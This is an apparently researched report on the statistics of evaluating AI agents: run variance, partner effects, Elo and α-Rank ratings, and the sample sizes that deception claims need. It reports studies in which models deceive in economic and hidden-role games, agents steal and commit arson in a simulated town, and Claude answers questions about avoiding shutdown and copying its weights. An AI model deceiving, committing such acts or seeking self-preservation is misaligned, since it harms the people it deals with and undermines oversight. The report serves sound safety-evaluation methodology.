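The spread in scores was never smaller at temperature 0, and in four cases it was larger. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and even the increase in standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.2 is not statistically significant by itself. Temperature 0 therefore did not make the scores stable, but there is too little data to conclude that it made them less stable. Temperature also affected how many tasks some agents solved. With nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature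 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both of its temperature settings.

Bjarnason and colleagues then calculated how many runs a fair comparison needs. To detect a true difference Δ between two agents whose run scores have standard deviation σ, each agent needs

*n* ≥ 2 × ( (*z*_(α/2) + *z*_β) × σ / Δ )²

runs. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. With σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2 points, the formula gives 2 × (2.8 × 0.75)² ≈ 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs. The table gives their results for the smallest, median and largest standard deviation they observed, with the number of episodes added in the last column.

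| True difference (points) | Runs if σ = 0.7 | Runs if σ = 1.5 | Runs if σ = 1.8 | Episodes per agent if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 | 4,500 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 |

Each run here consists of 500 tasks, so 9 runs are 4,500 episodes, and comparing two agents takes 9,000. Nine games of Werewolf per model would be nearly useless for such a comparison. With win rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 24 points, so the study could reliably detect only a gap of roughly 65 points.

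The smallest numbers in the table are also too low, because the formula assumes that researchers already know σ. A team that estimates σ from two runs per agent would need a gap of 4.3 standard errors for significance, instead of 1.96.

### Why the spread depends on the mix of tasks

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in how much their scores vary. Let *p*_i be the probability that an agent solves task *i*. The variance of a single attempt is *p*_i(1 − *p*_i), which is zero if the agent always or never solves the task and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if it solves the task half the time. If the attempts are independent, the variance of the score over *N* tasks is

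(1/*N*²) × Σ_i *p*_i(1 − *p*_i) = (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) / *N*.

Suppose an agent solves 30% of 500 tasks on average. If it has a 30% chance on every task, the standard deviation of its score across runs is √(0.21 / 500), or about 2.0 percentage points. If it always solves the same 150 tasks and never solves the other 350, every run scores exactly 30%.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In five attempts per task, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved about 16% of tasks every time, 37% sometimes, and 47% never. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but this would have been 2.1 points if all the tasks were equally hard. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, with mixed results on only 27% of tasks and a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

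The "sometimes" group also explains why extra attempts raise a score. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. In *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), taking the best of three attempts at office-software tasks raised the scores of four more recent models by about 8 points. In deception tests, the share of scenarios in which a model lied at least once in five episodes is useful for claims about whether the model can lie, but it overstates how often the model lies.

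Repeated runs of the same tasks measure only part of the uncertainty. If a model always lies in three of ten scenarios and never in the other seven, its deception rate will be 30% on every run, but ten new scenarios might give a very different rate. The total variance of a single result is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) plus the variance of *p* between tasks, where *p* is the probability of the measured outcome on a given task. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, the total is 0.226, and the spread of its run scores implies that about half of this variance comes from differences between tasks.

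### Separating real differences from repeat-to-repeat noise

Mustahsan and colleagues measured how much of the variance in agents' results came from differences between questions and how much came from repeating the same question. They asked agents most questions 64 times each, using GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tools, and 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether agents can combine information from several documents. On the hardest GAIA questions, the share of variance between questions, called the intraclass correlation, was 0.30 for GPT-4o with web search, so about 70% of the variance came from repeating the same question. For GPT-5 it was 0.63. Values across all models and question sets ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, too widely to give a typical figure for other studies.

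With *n* questions and *T* trials of each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b² / *n* + σ_w² / (*nT*),

where σ_b² is the variance between questions and σ_w² the variance between trials of the same question. For a fixed total of *nT* trials, only the first term depends on how researchers divide them, so they should use as many different questions as possible. If σ_b² is five times σ_w², 100 questions with four trials each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 trials each.

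The same paper recommends a simpler standard error that treats all *nT* trials as independent, which is the mistake described in the previous section. With 50 questions, 64 trials of each, 50% accuracy and an intraclass correlation of 0.6, the simpler formula gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The correct figure is about 5.5 points for a claim about questions of this kind in general.

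Mustahsan and colleagues argue that people choosing between agents should trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation rises too. This seems too strict, because the correlation can be low just because the questions are about equally hard, and enough questions and trials can establish a gain in accuracy whatever the correlation is.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, from October 2026, compares configurations instead of questions. It tested a coding agent on four tasks from astronomy and genomics, varying the model, the time limit, the information in the prompt and the instructions on reasoning and checking. Each of the 432 configurations attempted each task five times. In 42% of the pairs of configuration and task, the agent finished in some of the five runs but not in others. This share ranged from 18% on one task to 72% on another. The short time limits of 5, 10 or 20 minutes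 probably contributed.

Scores varied too. On the three tasks the study pooled, counting only runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations accounted for 46.1% of the variance and repetition for the other 53.9%. The 46.1% is the reliability of a single run, meaning the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between configurations. If ρ is the reliability of one run, the reliability of an average of *n* runs is

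ρ_n = *n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For five runs, this gives 5 × 0.461 / (1 + 4 × 0.461) ≈ 0.81, just above the common threshold of 0.8.

Reliability depends on how much the configurations differ, so five runs are not always enough. On a fourth task, nearly all configurations performed alike, and reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 54 runs of each. An average can also be good enough for ranking configurations but still be imprecise. On the least stable task, the typical 95% interval after five runs extended above and below the average by about 92% of the distance between a trivial score and the reference score.

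### What carries over to multi-agent games

The causes of variation should carry over to games, because every player is a language model that chooses tokens in the same way. Runs can also diverge at many points, since one game of Gao and colleagues' Werewolf contains about 59 decisions.

There is direct evidence that the same group of agents can give different results on different runs, although not from deception games. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, ran five-agent committees on 12 policy questions. Committees with identical instructions drifted apart on hosted models at temperature 0. In the health-policy scenario, the distance between the average preferences of different runs grew about 1.5-fold between rounds 3 and 20 when all five agents used the same model and had no assigned roles. It grew about fivefold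 when they used different models.

The same team then removed all randomness by running a model on their own hardware. Repeated runs were identical, but small changes in wording that preserved the meaning still led to different discussions and often to a different recommendation. Agents that judged the question once, without discussion, were usually less sensitive to the wording, which suggests that discussion amplified small differences. On the hosted models, letting agents see fewer earlier arguments slowed the drift in all four scenarios.

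Researchers have measured the sizes of these effects only for single agents, including the 2.2 to 6.0 point ranges, the standard deviations behind the power table, and the split between tasks and repeats. The finding that five runs are enough does not carry over to win rates. In Gao and colleagues' eight configurations, the good side won between 20.5% and 41.2% of games. After subtracting sampling error, differences between configurations explain only about 1.4% of the variance in who wins a single game. By the reliability formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take nearly 300 games per configuration. Eight configurations are too few for a precise figure, but the right number is clearly in the hundreds.

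It is also unclear how much of the variation in a hidden-role game comes from the deal and how much from the play. When Gao and colleagues used the same 200 seeds in two conditions, the good side won in both conditions on 20 seeds, against about 16 expected by chance. The correlation is only about 0.1, and the data are compatible with zero, so the deal seems to have had little effect on who won.

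Early divergence makes a particular game hard to predict or repeat, but it does not make a win rate less precise than the usual formula suggests. If the good side wins 30% of games, the variance of a single result is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, whether games diverge at the fifth token or the five-hundredth. As long as each game starts afresh with a new seed, the spread of the results already includes the effects of the deal, the word choices and the rounding. Server load and model updates, however, can affect many games in a row. If this makes games played on the same day resemble one another, a standard error that treats them as independent will be too small.

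## How the other agents change the result

A focal agent's deception rate depends on the other agents in the episode as well as on its own model and prompt. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a game called Weakest Link. Five agents each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each earns $3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 times its own effort, so a high effort pays off only if everyone else makes it too. Before choosing, the agents announce their intended efforts one after another, but they are free to choose differently.

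When all five agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, they kept to their announcements in all 1,000 cases. When one Claude agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents, it was deceptive in 60% of rounds if it announced first and in 13% if it announced last. Each percentage comes from 20 episodes of ten rounds, and rounds from the same episode are not independent. In the worst case, where Claude deceived in either all or none of the rounds of each episode, the standard errors would be about 11 and 8 points. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the rise from 0% to 60%, or the gap between 60% and 13%.

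The effect of speaking order suggests that some broken promises were not planned. An agent that speaks first may promise a high effort, hear the others announce a lower one, and cut its own effort to avoid losing money. When Claude spoke first, its choices were consistent with the GPT agents' announcements 91% of the time. But in 57% of the cases where it broke its word, its private plan already differed from its announcement, so a late change of mind accounts for less than half of them.

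Claude Opus 4.6 had a deception rate of 0% in one Weakest Link group and 60% in another, so neither rate means much without a description of the partners.

### A model with partner effects

A simple model separates these influences. Let *y*_ijk be the result of the *k*-th game between focal agent *i* and partner *j*, scored 1 if the focal agent deceived and 0 if it did not. Then

*y*_ijk = μ + *a*_i + *b*_j + *c*_ij + *e*_ijk.

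- μ is the average over all focal agents and partners.
- *a*_i is the focal-agent effect: how much more or less agent *i* deceives than average, whoever it plays with.
- *b*_j is the partner effect: how much partner *j* raises or lowers the deception of everyone it meets. A partner that asks many questions might make every werewolf lie more.
- *c*_ij is the pairing effect: whatever is peculiar to *i* and *j* together.
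- *e*_ijk is noise, which includes the deal, the word choices and everything else that differs when the same two agents play again.

Suppose the average deception rate is 30%, the focal agent adds 10 points, the partner adds 5 and the pairing subtracts 8. The focal agent then deceives this partner in 37% of games, but deceives in 40% on average across all partners.

David Kenny and colleagues developed the social relations model from the late 1970s to study how people see and treat one another. If Ann describes Ben as friendly, she may think well of everybody, Ben may be friendly to everybody, or the two may get on particularly well. Psychologists cannot tell which is true from one description, so they have every member of a group describe every other member. They also need to measure each pair more than once to tell a pairing effect from noise. Likewise, if each pair of AI models plays only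 one game, researchers cannot tell the two apart.

In a game with more than two players, *j* stands for the whole line-up of other agents. Line-ups often overlap, and two that share seven of their eight models give less information about partners in general than two with no model in common.

### Why more games against the same partner do not help

Suppose the focal agent plays *n* games against each of *J* partners, and the partners are a random sample of those that the claim is about. The focal agent's average then includes the mean of *J* partner effects, the mean of *J* pairing effects and the mean of *Jn* noise terms. Its variance is

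(σ_b² + σ_c²) / *J* + σ_e² / (*Jn*),

where σ_b² is the variance of the partner effects, σ_c² that of the pairing effects and σ_e² that of the noise. As with repeated trials of the same question, more games per partner shrink only the second term. Only more partners can shrink the first.

Suppose a test has a budget of 300 games, a combined partner and pairing variance of 0.01, and a noise variance of 0.21. The partner and pairing variance means that the focal agent's rate typically moves about 10 percentage points up or down from one partner to another. The noise variance is about that of a yes-or-no result with a rate of 30%.

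| Partners | Games per partner | Partner and pairing term | Noise term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.0100 | 0.0007 | 10.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0007 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 | 4.1 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.00003 | 0.0007 | 2.7 |

The usual formula, which ignores partners, gives a standard error of 2.6 points in every row, which is about four times too small when there is only one partner. Playing 30,000 games against that partner instead of 300 would lower the true standard error only from 10.3 to 10.0. In this example, 300 games against one partner estimate the focal agent's general rate about as precisely as one game against each of 21 different partners.

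The table also assumes that researchers know the partner variance. Normally they have to estimate it from how much results differ between partners, and three partners give a poor estimate. The 95% interval then needs a multiplier of 4.3 instead of 1.96, which makes the margin about 27 points. With ten partners, the multiplier is 2.26 and the margin is about 9 points. With one partner, the data contain no information about partner variance, so researchers can't calculate a valid interval for partners in general.

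As with scenarios, none of this matters if the claim is only about the partners in the test. A company that will always run its agent alongside the same two models can test it with those two, leaving only the noise term.

Comparisons between two focal agents are more precise if both play the same partners, because the partner effects cancel, although the pairing effects do not. Suppose 0.006 of the 0.01 variance comes from partners and 0.004 from pairings, and each focal agent plays 100 games against each of three partners. The standard error of the difference is about 6.4 percentage points if they share the partners and 9.0 if each has its own three.

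### How large partner effects can be

The variance of 0.01 is invented, but the study by Shi and colleagues gives an idea of a realistic value. They tested three models in six classic games from economics, with 20 episodes in each of 126 conditions. In every round, each agent writes a private plan, makes a public announcement, reads the other agents' announcements, and then acts. After seeing the results, it rates its trust in each of the others. The table shows the percentage of all self-play decisions in which agents broke their announcements.

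| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| El Farol Bar | 49 | 37 | 99 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74 | 54 | 10 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29 | 62 | 66 |
| Public Goods | 26 | 20 | 88 |
| Weakest Link | 15 | 0 | 25 |

Llama broke about 10% of its announcements in one game and 98.6% in another. The paper gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for "the same model", but the 0% is Claude's rate. The paper's point that one model's behavior can vary widely between games still holds.

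A high deception rate does not always mean harmful lying. In Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, and a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Everyone earns $3 if all order the cheap dish and $2 if all order the expensive one, but each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do. The GPT agents promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned almost the full $3.

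The group's history also affects the result. In Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents acted against every announcement they made in the first round, before they had seen any results, but against only 6% in the second. A one-round study would have reported a deception rate of 100%, while the rate over ten rounds was 27%.

Deception rates changed greatly with the partners. In Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 97% of cases when it played with copies of itself. As the only GPT agent in a group, it was deceptive in 21% to 27% of rounds with four Claude agents and in 51% to 68% with four Llama agents, depending on when it spoke. Across all six games and three models, averaging the first and last speaking positions, a model's rate in a given game had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points between the three kinds of partner (a variance of about 0.03). Sampling error could account for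 at most about a fifth of that variance, so 300 games against one kind of partner would still give a standard error of about 18 points.

Three models are too few for a precise estimate, and the rates for mixed groups should be treated with some caution. In the Diner's Dilemma game with one Claude agent and four GPT agents, the paper's text describes both models as truthful by the fourth round. If they stayed truthful, their average deception rates could be at most 30%, but the paper's table gives 44% for Claude and 66% for GPT.

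Some agents in mixed groups also earned much less than others. In Diner's Dilemma, a Llama agent that announced first in a group with four Claude agents earned $0.02 a round, while each Claude agent earned $2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, while Claude and GPT treat them as cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing and bind nobody.

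The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Llama's choices matched the Claude agents' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claude agents' choices matched Llama's 80% of the time, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. With GPT partners, the difference was in the predicted direction, at 52% for Llama and 43% for the GPT agents. The payoffs in the Claude group also fit a simpler explanation, in which the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about half the time, for whatever reason. An experiment that controlled the announcements and measured how each model responded could distinguish between the two explanations.

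### Self-play and mixed populations

Self-play uses the same model for every player, so it tests a model with only one kind of partner, no matter how many games it includes. For example, the deception rates that Bhandary and colleagues and Milkowski and Weninger reported come from games among copies of the same model.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* found that copies of a model tend to make the same choices. This may help two werewolves tell matching stories, but it may equally help a villager guess what a werewolf would say. Self-play is the right test for a system that will consist of copies. It is also useful for studying the rules of a game, because a rule change cannot favour one model over another when every player is the same model.

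A study that always groups the same four models together has tested only one combination, even though its population is mixed. To separate the effect of the agent being tested from that of its partners, researchers have to change one while keeping the other fixed. For instance, they can put each model in turn in the same role with the same partners, then repeat this with other partners.

### One run of Emergence World

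Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents needed credits to stay alive and could vote on new laws. They had tools for punching, stealing and arson, although the rules prohibited all three. In four towns every agent ran on the same model, and the fifth had a mixture of the four models. A company blog post from May 2026 with the same title, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, gives these results:

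| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

Claude agents committed no crimes in a town with only Claude agents but committed some in the mixed town. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole ecosystem and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

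The paper reports little evidence for the second claim. Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town, committed three violations in 4,122 actions, all on day 10. The other Claude agent committed none. Flora, an arsonist running on Gemini, had burned Kade's home and the town library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

The three acts belong to one quarrel, so they are closer to one observation than to three. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude-only town without a violation. But if one outburst were equally likely at any of Kade's actions in either town, it would fall in the mixed town 69% of the time, because Kade was more active there. The other nine agents in the Claude-only town also committed no violations, which strengthens the contrast, but one event is far too little to estimate a rate. Since the Claude-only town had no arsonist, the comparison cannot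 show whether Kade had learned bad habits or was retaliating.

Living among other models apparently made the Claude agents deceive less, even though it made them commit more crimes. The researchers checked suspicious statements against the town's records and confirmed 18 deceptive ones in the Claude-only town, more than in any other town, and none by the Claude agents in the mixed town. Most of the 18 came from agents that begged for credits while hiding their own. These counts are also weak evidence, because a lie told to five agents counted five times, and the Claude-only town had ten Claude agents while the mixed town had two.

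Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and says the overall pattern was the same, but all these figures come from one "representative" run of each. The sample size for a claim about a configuration is therefore one, even though the five runs contain 70,489 logged actions. Choosing a typical run also leaves out the unusual ones, which readers would need to judge how much the results vary. The count for the mixed town is also uncertain, since the paper lists 237 violations and the blog post lists 352.

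The published figures support the claims that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 can steal when another agent provokes it, and that towns with the same rules can end very differently. They are not enough to establish a crime rate for any model, and Akkil and colleagues say that they make no statistical claims about model rankings. Press coverage was less careful. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) presents the numbers as results for each model without mentioning repeat runs, and its headline calls Claude the safest.

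### Tipping points and averages

Emergence AI also reports that agent societies reach tipping points, where cooperation either takes hold fully or collapses. Its evidence comes from comparing towns that ran on different models, so it does not show that the same configuration can produce both outcomes. The idea is still plausible because agents respond to one another. One theft can provoke another, and a group that starts retaliating may not stop.

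In Weakest Link, if everyone else chooses effort 5, an agent's best choice is also 5. If one agent drops to 1, the best choice for all the others is also 1, because any extra effort is wasted. A group can settle at any effort level, and a small event in an early round may decide which one. The all-Claude groups earned the maximum of $5 in every round, while the all-GPT groups averaged $0.62.

Very different sets of games can have the same average. Suppose 5% of an agent's statements are deceptive in each of ten games, and 95% are in each of another ten. The average is 50%, the same as if half its statements were deceptive in every game, but no game was close to 50%. The averages in *When Agents Lie* don't show which kind of pattern occurred. In Weakest Link, one GPT agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned $3.79 a round, which could mean that every group settled a little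 below the top, or that most stayed at the top and a few fell far below it.

The payoffs in Volunteer's Dilemma have two peaks by design. An agent that volunteers gets $0 and one that does not gets $1, but if nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5. The all-Claude groups lost an average of $1.39, which no agent can lose in a single round. A much more useful summary is how often nobody volunteered, which the rules imply was between 28% and 38% of rounds.

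Small samples can miss one of the peaks. If a group collapses in one game out of five, a study of five games has a 33% chance of containing no collapses, and a study of ten games has an 11% chance. Plotting the result of every game shows whether there are two peaks. If there are, researchers can report the share of games that end at each peak as a yes-or-no rate, with the game as the unit, alongside the average result for the games at each peak.

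### Ratings and results that go in circles

When many models play one another, researchers often turn the results into a rating. The most common system is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. It gives each player one number, *R*, and predicts that A beats B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400)).

In the Elo system, a model rated 100 points above its opponent has a predicted 64% chance of winning. After each game, the winner gains points and the loser loses some, with larger changes when the result is more surprising. Each model has a single rating that applies against every opponent, so Elo doesn't account for pairing effects, where a model does better or worse against a particular opponent than their ratings predict.

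Elo ratings fail to predict results that are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a deception game, an aggressive bluffer might fool trusting models but fail against suspicious ones, and the suspicious ones might lose to quieter liars. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%. Each model wins half its games, so all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts 50% for every match. Running more games makes the ratings more precise but doesn't improve the predictions.

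The ratings also depend on which models take part. If someone enters an exact copy of C, A has two opponents that usually beat it, and its average falls from 50% to 43%. B gains an opponent it usually beats and rises to 57%. B now leads the table although no model has changed. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) shows that redundant data can bias Elo-based ratings of language models, and proposes ratings based on game theory that are robust to such copies.

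*α-Rank* (2019) describes another method that can handle circular results. Roughly, the method models a population in which players keep switching to agents that do better against the current opponents, and it ranks the possible line-ups by how much time the population spends in each. In the example above, the population would keep cycling through the models, and none would rank above the others.

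### How many games a ranking needs

In a round-robin, every model plays every other the same number of times, so no model gets a better rating from easier opponents. Researchers can also look for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The Kaggle Game Arena plays over a hundred matches between every pair of models for its chess leaderboard, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*. With 100 matches, the margin of error for an evenly matched pair is about 10 percentage points. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a Werewolf tournament with seven models and ten matches per pair. The margin for a single pair is then about 31 percentage points, so the results could hardly reveal a cycle. Each model's overall win rate, based on 60 matches, has a margin of about 13 percentage points, even before allowing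 for the small number of opponents.

Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, worked out how many games are enough to guarantee a correct α-Rank ranking. If payoffs lie between −*M* and *M*, and any two agents facing the same opponents differ by at least Δ in their average payoff, then the ranking is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if each line-up plays more than

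*N* = 8 × *M*² × ln(2*SK* / δ) / Δ²

games. Here *K* is the number of players in a game and *S* is the number of possible line-ups, counting who sits where.

If ten models play a two-player game with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a 10-point gap in win rates is a payoff gap of 0.2. For 95% confidence, *N* is 8 × ln(8,000) / 0.04, or about 1,800 games for each of the 45 pairs and about 81,000 in total. If the smallest gap is 5 points, every pair needs four times as many games. This is a worst-case guarantee that every comparison is correct, so a ranking that only has to be roughly correct needs fewer games.

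Rowland and colleagues also simulated noisy games from known win rates to compare their rankings with the true ones. Reasonably accurate rankings took around 1,000 games per line-up, both for ten football-playing agents and for a simple three-player version of poker. To reduce the number of games, they then tried stopping each comparison once the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped and using the remaining games for undecided comparisons. The football agents required 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions of the method used all 100,000 games allowed. The method in *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (Rashid, Zhang and Ciosek, 2021) instead chooses whichever game should reveal most about the ranking, which avoids using games on close comparisons that hardly affect it.

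Ranking models this way is much harder in Werewolf. Ten models can fill eight seats in 100 million ways, so a tournament can play only a tiny fraction of them. The ranking is therefore based on a sample of line-ups, and its uncertainty includes the partner and pairing terms as well as the noise.

Kaggle ranks chess by Elo but Werewolf by an "Equilibrium Rating". In a game-theoretic equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy, and ratings built on one can allow for circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kelly, who announced the leaderboard in February 2026, does not explain the calculation but says that success means playing both villager and werewolf. A model could therefore rank high mainly because it detects lies well, so anyone interested in deception needs separate results for each role.

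## How many episodes each kind of claim needs

One episode can show that a model is able to deceive, but comparing two models can take hundreds of episodes per model. The figures below use 95% confidence and, for comparisons, 80% power. They assume that the episodes are independent and that the claim covers only the conditions tested.

| Claim about the focal agent | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| It can deceive | 1, if the label is right |
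| It deceives in less than 10% of episodes | 29, all honest |
| It deceives in less than 1% of episodes | 299, all honest |
| It deceives in less than 0.1% of episodes | 2,995, all honest |
| It deceives in about 50% of episodes, within 10 points | 96 |
| It deceives in about 50% of episodes, within 5 points | 384 |
| It deceives in 30% of episodes and another model in 20% | 290 per model |
| It deceives in 25% of episodes and another model in 20% | 1,090 per model |

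### Showing that a model can deceive

When a claim rests on a single episode, the main risk is that the episode was mislabeled. An AI judge that wrongly flags 2% of honest episodes has an 87% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100, so someone needs to read the flagged episode before treating it as proof.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) made a claim of this kind about 38 models in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted the board game *Secret Hitler*, in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. Each model played the Fascist Leader and read a script of five finished rounds and the start of a sixth, in which the other players demanded to know which side it was on. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them. The model then wrote one speech, and the researchers checked whether it admitted its role.

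All 38 models lied at least once. The prompt told them to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so this is evidence of capability. It comes from single replies to a script instead of live play between agents.

The study gives much weaker evidence about rates. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the researchers left out error bars because they had too few trials for meaningful intervals. Even whether a model lies at least once depends on the number of trials. A model that lies 20% of the time has a 36% chance of lying at least once in two trials and a 99.9% chance in 30. Two lies in two trials are consistent with any true rate above about 22%, while 30 lies in 30 trials rule out rates below about 90%.

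Missing records are another problem. The paper gives Grok 3 the lowest deception rate of any model, 20%, or 2 of 10 trials. But according to a note on its chart, only 2 of the 10 Grok trials remained after an account closed. The 2 could therefore be the number of trials in which Grok lied or the number of surviving records. If Grok did lie in 2 of 10 trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 6% to 51%. The researchers also lost every trial of at least two other models when the website hosting them shut down. Losing transcripts weakens an existence claim more than a small sample does, because the transcript is the evidence.

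### Showing that a model does not deceive

If an agent deceives in a share *p* of episodes, the chance of seeing no deception in *n* independent episodes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent tells no lies in n episodes, the 95% upper bound on the share of episodes in which it lies is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 episodes without a lie, the upper bound is about 1%. After ten, the exact formula gives 26%, so an agent that lies in a quarter of all episodes could still be honest in all ten.

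The formula also gives a lower bound when the observed rate is 100%. In the *Peer Evaluation* game, where a misaligned model can confess or deceive, Pham ran 40 rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro and fewer with the other models, in some cases only 20, because the results hardly varied. Twenty deceptions in 20 rounds put the lower bound on the true rate at 86%, and 40 in 40 put it at 93%. A model that confessed in one round out of eight could still have produced the 20-round result. Pham acknowledges that the smaller samples may have missed rare patterns.

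*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a clean result in one setting can be weak evidence about another. In its five-player game, each agent secretly chooses at the start of each of three missions whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors sabotage the mission while trying to avoid suspicion. The researchers kept the rules the same but set the game in ten themes, from a fantasy quest to a hospital. They ran over 1,000 games with 12 models, and each model played at least 30 games in every theme.

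Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation rate rounded to 100% in five themes, including the hospital and policing. Thirty hospital games without a defection would put an upper bound of about 10% on the share of games with one. In the fantasy theme, which had identical rules, Claude chose to defect in 24% of missions, so the hospital result was a poor guide to the fantasy game.

Missed lies and clustering also weaken the bound. If a judge catches only half of deceptive episodes, the bound doubles, so 300 apparently clean episodes support an upper bound of about 2% instead of 1%. Clustering is harder to correct for, because data with no deceptions contain no information about how strongly deceptions cluster. In the worst case, a model always lies in some scenarios and never in others. Then 300 clean episodes from ten scenarios count as only ten observations, and the model might still lie in up to 26%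 of scenarios.

### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

A bound of 1% gives little assurance if people will use the model millions of times. An agent that deceives once in 10,000 episodes has a 97% chance of passing a 300-episode test, but would deceive about 100 times in a million episodes. Bounding the rate at one in a million by direct testing would take about three million episodes without deception. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models in general, that behaviour developers never observe is likely to become prominent after release.

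Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such behaviour from much smaller tests. Instead of recording whether one answer to a query was bad, they estimated the query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows the behaviour. If the queries in a deployment have elicitation probabilities *p*_1 to *p*_*n*, the chance of at least one bad answer is

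1 − (1 − *p*_1) × (1 − *p*_2) × … × (1 − *p*_*n*).

With 10,000 queries at 0.01% each, this comes to 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Much of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, which a small test will probably not include. The researchers found that the highest probabilities grow fairly regularly as the number of queries increases. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and the top one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. This tenfold step in rarity shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that each further factor of ten shrinks it by another quarter, to 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and 1.69 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of about 2%.

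The method plots −log(−log *p*) for the ten highest values in the test against the logarithm of how rare each value is, then fits a straight line. The straight line follows from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, assuming the tail has a common shape called the Gumbel distribution.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the chance of at least one bad answer, based on 1,000 queries, were typically off by a factor of about 20. Errors of this size are small enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but too large to support a precise rate.

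They also tested behaviour closer to scheming. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. For questions where no tested prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the values. The researchers note that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

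Jones and colleagues did not test deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries in both. That assumption is doubtful in multi-agent settings, where new partners can create situations that no test included. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. For most experiments, the researchers could read the probability of a fixed answer directly from the model, but when they had to sample answers, they drew at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. Estimating an elicitation probability for a whole game would require replaying the same starting situation many times, with dozens of decisions in each replay.

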